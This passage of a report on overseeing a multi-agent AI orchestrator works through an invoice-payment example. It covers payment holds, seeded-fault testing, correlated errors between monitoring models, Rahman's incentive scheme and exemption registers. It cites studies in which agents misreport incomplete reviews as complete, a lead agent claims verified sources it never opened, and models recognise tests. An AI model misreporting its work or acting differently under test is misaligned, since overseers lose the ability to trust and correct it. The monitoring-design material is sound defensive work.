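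The rates come from programmers' work at one company, and an orchestrator's handoffs could produce more or fewer false alarms. The calculation also supports a mixed design, in which a person reviews rare actions, such as changes of bank account, and a check with a very low false-block rate covers frequent ones.

### A set of checks for the invoice company

The invoice company could leave the orchestrator's planning alone and add six checks.

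| Check | Power | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| A log of every message, outside the agents' reach | Record | The software that carries the messages |
| A hold on any change to a supplier's bank account or phone number | Delay, then veto | The supplier database, until the finance officer confirms the change |
| A comparison of each instruction with the officer's request | Delay | A model that the company chose, with alerts to the officer |
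| Permission to pay only this week's invoices, expiring on Friday evening | Veto | The banking software |
| A list of changed records and workers' warnings, attached to the final report | Review before payment | An ordinary program working from the log |
| A stop button for the whole job | Suspend | The finance officer or the duty engineer |

On Monday, the orchestrator would still plan the work, choose the workers and act on the note on the packaging supplier's invoice. Its instruction to the records worker would contain an account number that isn't in the officer's request, and the comparison might or might not flag this. Either way, the database would put the change on hold, and the officer would call the supplier on the number already on file to find out whether it had changed banks. Meanwhile, the other eleven payments would go ahead.

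The hold covers phone numbers because a thief could otherwise change the supplier's number one week and its bank account the next, and the officer's call would go to the thief. Because the hold is in the database, it applies whichever agent gives the order, including one that nobody has listed.

On Friday, the attached list would also show the officer the supplier's name, the old and new account numbers and a link to the invoice, instead of "one supplier record was updated". If the reading worker had warned about an odd email address, she would see the warning in the worker's own words, so the list would also give workers a way to reach a human without extra work.

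The company could reasonably do without several stronger measures. Having the officer approve each plan would take time every week and wouldn't reveal the problem, since the plan to correct differing records sounds sensible. Four orchestrators with a voting system would be expensive. A safety lead might be worth adding if the company later ran jobs too large for one person to look at the whole result.

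These checks would not catch every error. If the reading worker misreads €1,200 as €12,000, they might miss it, but a simple rule comparing each amount with the supplier's past invoices would probably catch it. The officer could also confirm a change without making the call. A field for the time of the call and the name of the person she spoke to would make that harder to do by habit.

### Who monitors the monitor?

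Every monitor can fail, and adding another above it creates one more monitor to check. But a monitor needs less supervision than an orchestrator if it has less power. A monitor that can only hold a payment and alert the officer can cause a delay or miss a theft, but it cannot send money anywhere. The company can check it by counting its verdicts and planting faults for it to catch, and can replace some of the monitor's work with fixed rules that an engineer can read in full.

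The chain also ends with people. At the invoice company, the officer is responsible for the payments, and somebody else in the company should be able to see the log of her approvals. This means that no agent makes the final judgment on whether the checks worked, though the system could still fail.

### A new single point of failure

*Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that a central orchestrator is fragile because the whole job depends on it and it can become a bottleneck. A monitor that has to approve everything would add a second agent with the same weakness. If the monitor went down, all work would stop, and an attacker who could trigger the monitor could stop the work at will.

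The solution is to decide in advance, for each action, what happens when the monitor doesn't respond. At the invoice company, reading invoices and preparing transfers can continue, since no money leaves the bank before Friday. Changes to bank accounts should wait. A monitor that fails on Tuesday and recovers on Wednesday would then cause almost no disruption. It also helps to put checks in separate systems, so that the database can hold a change even when the model that compares instructions is offline.

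This reasoning depends on a delay doing less harm than an error, which is usually true for supplier payments. In a hospital or a power grid, blocking an urgent action could do more damage than allowing a doubtful one, so a person needs a quick way to overrule the monitor.

### Errors that models share

A monitor may make the same mistake as the orchestrator it watches. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for models that judge which of two answers is better. They used ten judges, made from five small open models with two styles of prompt each. They then estimated how many independent judges the group was worth:

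effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.206, the result is about 3.5.

Better models made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. To see the effect on a monitor, suppose two models are each wrong with probability p. The chance that both are wrong is

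p² + ρp(1 − p).

If p is 8%, two independent models would both be wrong 0.64% of the time. With a correlation of 0.56, the figure is about 4.8%, more than seven times as high.

Using a monitor from another company may therefore help less than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors than models from different developers, and Mao and colleagues found that orchestrators changed course more often when the correction came from another model family. But among the frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was about the same across companies as within one. The AI Village also used models from several companies and still searched for an invented contact list.

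Hossain and colleagues found much more independence between strong and weak models. The average correlation between a frontier judge and a small open one was 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones roughly doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies alone. A small, different model may be useful as a source of alerts, but it shouldn't be able to outvote a better one.

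These results all concern judgements about answers, and the figures for monitoring an agent's actions could differ. A check that uses no language model is a more dependable remedy. A phone call to the supplier or a rule that compares two account numbers can still fail, but not because a model misread the note on the invoice.

### Private data in one place

A monitor that reads everything gathers sensitive data in one place. The invoice company's log would contain bank details, prices and perhaps personal information that the company had deliberately divided among three workers, and anyone who broke into the log would get all of it. Replicating the orchestrator, as in Castro and Liskov's design, would make this worse, because every copy needs the data and any faulty copy could leak it. Castro and Liskov say that their method does not address privacy.

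Instructions to keep secrets are poor protection. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models summarising meetings for several parties leaked private information in roughly 40% of cases, even though the prompt told them what to protect. It is better not to give the monitor the information at all.

Reid and colleagues describe a way to do this with placeholders. Agents work with a label such as "account A", and a trusted program substitutes the real number only after checking that the recipient may have it. The invoice monitor usually needs only a yes or no on whether the number on the invoice matches the one on file, which an ordinary program can provide. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests going further with cryptographic proofs, which let one party show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. These proofs are useful between companies that don't trust each other,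 but are probably excessive for one company's invoices.

The finance officer still needs the real account number when she phones the supplier. She can open just that record for the call, and the company can delete the rest of the log once the period for audits and disputes has passed.

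## Testing the checks and keeping exemptions from returning

The invoice company could run its six checks for a year without an alert and still not know whether the orchestrator had behaved well or the checks had stopped working. A tester can find out with seeded faults, which are errors put into the system on purpose to see whether a check catches them.

### Where to place the faults

Reid and colleagues recommend introducing faults at the points where agents exchange work, read memory or use tools. Their examples include corrupted results, late replies and tools that contradict each other. To test a check on the orchestrator, the tester should also alter the orchestrator's plan and final report.

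| Place | Seeded fault | What should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's plan | The plan skips the comparison with supplier records | Nothing yet, unless somebody reads the log |
| Handoff to a worker | The instruction contains a different account number | The hold in the supplier database |
| Handoff back | An amount changes from €1,200 to €12,000 | The orchestrator, or a rule that compares past invoices |
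| Final report | The report omits a changed supplier record | The list of changes that a program attaches from the log |
| Finance officer's approval | A request to confirm an account change that the supplier never made | The officer's phone call |

The software that carries the messages is the best place to make these changes. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, altered messages after one agent wrote them and before the next read them. They also ran every task on the same software without a fault, to separate the fault's effect from ordinary failures. Of the 16,200 faults they scheduled, 318 never reached their target, and they left those out of the results. A company should also leave out faults that never arrive, because its checks had no chance to catch them.

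The choice of fault strongly affects the result. When messages with missing content caused tasks to fail, 76.2% of the failures gave no immediate warning, whereas every failure gave an immediate warning when the final evidence never arrived. A test that only deletes messages would therefore make almost any system look good. The most informative faults are well-formed messages with something wrong or missing.

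Tests of the checks should also include faults planted in the final report, because agents often leave out gaps in their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files that contained planted defects. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. A separate experiment required six of the models to delegate to workers. More of the reviews were then complete, but the reports still hid the gap in 83–100% of the incomplete ones, depending on the model.

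Smyth and colleagues also checked that each defect was a fair test. Before running any agents, they listed the files and lines needed to find it. They then confirmed that a model given only those files could find the defect, that the model reported nothing once the defect was removed, and that every listed file was necessary. Without such checks, a missed defect could mean either that the monitor is poor or that the defect was impossible to find.

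A seeded fault must not cause real harm. The false account number should belong to the company, and somebody should be responsible for removing the fault before Friday's payments. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) labels each injected fault in the record of the run, which makes cleanup easier, but the monitor must not be able to see the labels.

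### What counts as a catch

For each fault, the tester should record whether the check flagged it, whether the alert reached a person, and whether anyone stopped the action in time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that an error was detected in about a third of them, but no detection led to a response that removed the error's effects. Counting only alerts would have made those systems look much safer than they were.

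The same test works for people. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping invented failures, known bad outputs or replays of past near misses into human reviewers' approval queue. If a past case has no known answer, someone first examines it with plenty of time, and the company then compares that judgment with what reviewers catch at their normal workload. The finance officer should know that tests happen, but not when the next one is coming.

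The quality of a review also depends on what the reviewers read. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, put defects into a simulated supply chain of six agents and asked another model, the auditor, where each defect had entered. In one version of the chain, no agent had named the step where the defect entered in 59.5% of the defective cases. The auditor found the right step in 4.1% of those cases when it read the agents' reports and in 60.3% when it read the original documents.

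Arslan then removed a single clause from the reports, the one in which each agent named the step it suspected. The auditor's accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2% where the agents had been wrong, but fell from 70.5% to 55.7% where one of them had been right. If w is the share of cases in which the agents are wrong, removing the clause breaks even when

41.2w = 14.7(1 − w),

which gives w of about 26%. The threshold will vary, since in a second simulation, of software development, removing the clause had no clear cost. The invoice company can run its seeded faults twice, once with the orchestrator's conclusions visible to the monitor and once without, and keep the version that catches more.

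### How many faults are enough?

NASA faces a similar problem when it inspects metal parts for cracks. According to *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021), inspections of critical parts on crewed spacecraft must find at least 90% of flaws, with 95% confidence. One approved test uses at least 29 specimens with artificial flaws of the same size.

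The number comes from a short calculation. If a monitor misses 10% of faults, the chance that it catches all 29 is

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047, or 4.7%.

Catching 29 out of 29 faults would therefore be surprising for a monitor that missed 10% or more, so the result supports a miss rate below 10% with 95% confidence. With 28 faults, a monitor that misses 10% has a 5.2% chance of catching them all, which is just above the 5% cutoff. To support a miss rate below 5%, a monitor has to catch 59 out of 59, and for 1%, 299 out of 299. A single miss among 29 raises the upper limit to about 15%. The tester must also choose the number of faults in advance, since stopping as soon as the results look good would make the monitor seem better than it is.

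The calculation assumes that the faults are independent. Changing the account numbers in 29 nearly identical invoices is close to repeating one test 29 times, because a model that spots one change will probably spot them all. If a company spreads 29 faults across the plan, the handoffs and the final report, the result applies to that mixture, not to each place separately. The company would need 29 faults in each place to support the same claim about each.

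Above all, the calculation assumes that seeded faults are about as hard to catch as real ones. Koshti and colleagues distinguish deliberately cut flaws from natural ones because the two can produce different signals in an inspection instrument. Seeded and real faults in an orchestrator could differ in a similar way. If a tester changes an account number in transit, the orchestrator's messages contain no argument for the new number, whereas one that had believed the thief's note would probably give a plausible reason. Some seeded faults should therefore start as false notes on invoices, so that the orchestrator makes the mistake itself. The company can also replay real incidents to see whether the monitor catches them about as often as seeded faults.

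Clean jobs belong in the test as well. As Koshti and colleagues point out, an inspector who calls everything a flaw finds 100% of the flaws. Arslan's score corrects for this by subtracting false alarms:

J = share of faulty jobs flagged − share of clean jobs flagged.

A monitor that flags 90% of faulty jobs and 80% of clean ones scores only 0.10.

### Reading a sample of real jobs

Seeded faults test for problems that somebody has already imagined. To find others, people have to read some real jobs, and the chance of success depends on how many they read. If reviewers read a random 5% of runs and spot 80% of the problems in the runs they read, each bad run has a 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 chance of being caught. If there are 20 bad runs, the chance of catching at least one is

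1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56, or 56%.

Enlarging the sample helps more than improving the reviewers' skill. Doubling the sample to 10% of runs raises the chance of catching at least one of the 20 to 81%, while perfect reviewers who still read 5% would reach only 64%. Reviewers with the original skill would need to read about 17% of runs to have a 95% chance. Even then, they might catch just one of the 20, and only after the money was gone.

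These figures assume that the sample is random, that the orchestrator can't influence or predict it, and that reviewers have an independent 80% chance of catching each bad run they read. If all 20 bad runs contain the same trick, reviewers may recognise it every time or never. With an 80% chance that they know the trick, the chance of catching at least one bad run falls to 0.80 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or about 51%.

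The invoice company runs one job a week, so a 5% sample would cover only two or three jobs a year. It would be better for the company to examine every job that changes a bank account and a few of the others, chosen at random.

Reid and colleagues suggest a demanding way to use the sample, in which reviewers reconstruct a finished job from its records and explain what happened, why, what evidence the agents used and where somebody could have stepped in. The company then measures how accurate the reconstruction was, how long it took, which handoffs the reviewers missed and how confident they were. If a reviewer can't find out why the packaging supplier's account changed, the log needs more detail or the reviewer needs better tools for searching it.

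### Rahman's answer to an idle monitor

A monitor may also report that all is well without looking. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), the economist David Rahman proposed a solution for cases where nobody else can see the monitor's effort.

In an example from Rahman's 2010 draft, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him a fixed wage, he can skip the count. If she adds a bonus for finding a mismatch, or for finding none, he can give that answer every night without counting. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

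The formal version has a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. The principal secretly tells Friday to work with probability μ and to shirk with probability 1 − μ. Robinson doesn't know which instruction Friday received. He earns 1/μ for correctly reporting work, 1/(1 − μ) for correctly reporting shirking and nothing for a wrong report. If checking costs him 1 in effort, an honest check leaves him with

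μ × 1/μ + (1 − μ) × 1/(1 − μ) − 1 = 1.

If Robinson skips the check and always reports work, he expects μ × 1/μ = 1, and always reporting shirking also gives him an expected 1. He therefore loses nothing by checking, and slightly higher payments would make checking the better choice. The principal doesn't need a second monitor to assess Robinson's report, because the principal already knows the answer.

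Rahman notes that the scheme breaks down if Friday tells Robinson about the secret instruction, or if Robinson is the person who gives it. Rare tests also require large payments. If Friday shirks on 5% of days, the employer has to pay Robinson 20 times the cost of checking for each correct report of shirking, which a real employer may not be able to afford.

Adding more monitors may not help if they can make deals with one another. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) studied a chain in which each monitor watches the next and neighbours can make deals to avoid punishment. He concluded that "no one" will guard the guardians when rewards and punishments are limited.

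### Planting worker errors for the orchestrator to report

Part of an orchestrator's job is to monitor its workers, so a company can adapt Rahman's idea to test it. The orchestrator takes Robinson's place and the workers take Friday's. The message software changes a worker's result on its way back to the orchestrator, for example by turning €1,200 into €12,000, and the company checks whether the final report mentions the problem. The company can't send the secret instruction through the orchestrator, because that would reveal the answer.

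The orchestrator might have the reading worker check again, receive the correct amount and not report the error. The payment would then be correct, but the finance officer would not know that a worker had returned a wrong result. The company should therefore give separate scores for correcting the error and for reporting it.

Many orchestrators may do badly at first. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found no run in its collection where an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. In one run, the lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sources itself.

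The adaptation fails in one basic respect because a model, unlike Bob, has no pay to lose. The test measures the model's behaviour but doesn't improve it, so people have to act on a bad result, for instance by changing the model or adding a check that doesn't depend on the model.

Rewards during training are the closest equivalent to pay. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Without an untrained version to compare them with, we can't rule out that the training helped, but it clearly did not solve the problem.

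A model may also recognise the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models, when asked, can tell test transcripts from real ones far more often than chance. They may also recognise a test without saying so. How much this changes their behaviour is less clear, because some of the experiments the paper cites found large effects and others found small ones. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that recognising a test can skew the results in either direction, since a model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

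The best defence is to make tests resemble ordinary work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that if test and real tasks come from the same mix, the tasks themselves will raise the same suspicions in testing as in real use. The invoice company should therefore plant errors in real weekly jobs, avoid supplier names such as "Test Ltd", and keep notes about tests out of any file the orchestrator can read.

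In *Covert Testing*, the US Transportation Security Administration explains that airport security officers learn to spot its secret tests, so the testers start again with harder ones. A company should likewise replace its seeded faults regularly, especially if the orchestrator retains memory between jobs.

### Replaying jobs with a different orchestrator

A company can also give a sample of finished jobs to an orchestrator built on another developer's model. The second orchestrator receives the same request and source documents, but its tools are switched off and it never sees the first one's plan. A reviewer then compares their decisions. In the packaging supplier's case, the first orchestrator accepted the note about the new account, while the second might have asked the finance officer. The reviewer would look into that difference but ignore any difference in the order in which they read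 the invoices.

To allow for chance differences, the company should first replay several jobs with the original orchestrator and measure how much its own plans vary. If it asks about a new bank account in only half of the replays, the company should record that inconsistency as a finding.

The comparison becomes less reliable after the plans diverge. If the second orchestrator sends the reading worker a new question, the saved records contain no answer. The company can stop the comparison there or run a copy of the worker to get an answer. A tool such as *AgentCheck* (2026), which sits between an agent and its tools, can change a chosen tool result during a comparison. An engineer can use this to test whether one piece of false information caused the difference.

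Agreement between the two orchestrators is weak evidence that a plan was sound, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. They can also fail because they lack the same information. When Zhou and colleagues reran tasks with faults in them, changing the model rescued only 0.2–4.5% of failed runs, while a design that gave the evidence a second route to the final decision rescued 19.3–27.0%.

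### A register of exemptions

Some exemptions are reasonable, but each one should be listed in a register that someone outside the team running the orchestrator can inspect. Suppose the invoice company starts using its orchestrator for payroll, and an outside contractor reads the monitoring alerts. The company doesn't want the contractor to see salaries, so it exempts the payroll instructions from the contractor's review.

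| Entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| What is exempt | The contractor's review of the orchestrator's instructions to the payroll worker |
| Reason | The instructions contain salaries |
| Owner | The head of finance |
| Substitute check | A program compares each salary with last month's, and the payroll manager signs off every difference |
| Evidence of the check | The signed list for each month |
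| End date | 31 March, when payroll jobs stop unless somebody renews the exemption |
| Next coverage review | At the next change of model or software, or on 31 March if that comes first |

The reason for an exemption should be specific enough that someone can later tell whether it still applies. For example, "the contractor can see salaries" stops applying if the company brings the review in-house, whereas "confidential" could justify an exemption forever. The owner should be a named person with the power to end the exemption, but not someone whose work the exemption makes easier.

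The evidence line matters because a substitute check can exist only on paper, as several did under Enron's waiver. Exempt work should stop by default on the end date, so that nobody can extend an exemption by forgetting about it. A fixed date also prompts a review even when nobody suspects a problem, as a bank's required absences do.

Every change to the model, software, monitor, tools or permissions requires a new coverage review, in which an engineer rebuilds the coverage table from a real run, compares the number of events with the number of verdicts, and repeats the seeded faults. The old test results describe the old version, so even a score of 29 out of 29 is weak evidence about an orchestrator that has since changed models.

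### Signs that an exemption has returned

A register can't list exemptions that nobody knows about. METR, for example, found a bug that had left workers' calls unmonitored. An engineer can look for such exemptions in the system's records.

| Sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| The orchestrator's events hold steady but the monitor's verdicts fall | An update has disconnected the monitor |
| An agent appears in the log but not in the coverage table | Somebody has added an agent, or a worker has started one |
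| The monitor raises no alerts and nobody has planted a fault for months | The monitor has failed, or the testing has stopped |
| Seeded faults produce alerts, but nobody responds | The alerts go to a former employee or back to the orchestrator |
| Approvals get faster while the queue gets longer | Reviewers are approving without reading |
| Actions go ahead when the monitor times out | Somebody has changed the default from "block" to "allow" |
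| Reviewers can explain a job only from the orchestrator's summary | The log no longer keeps the original messages |
| Somebody keeps renewing an exemption for the same reason | A temporary arrangement has become permanent |

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. For example, approvals may get faster because the jobs have become simpler. Planting a fault at the suspect point is usually the quickest way to find out whether there is a real problem.
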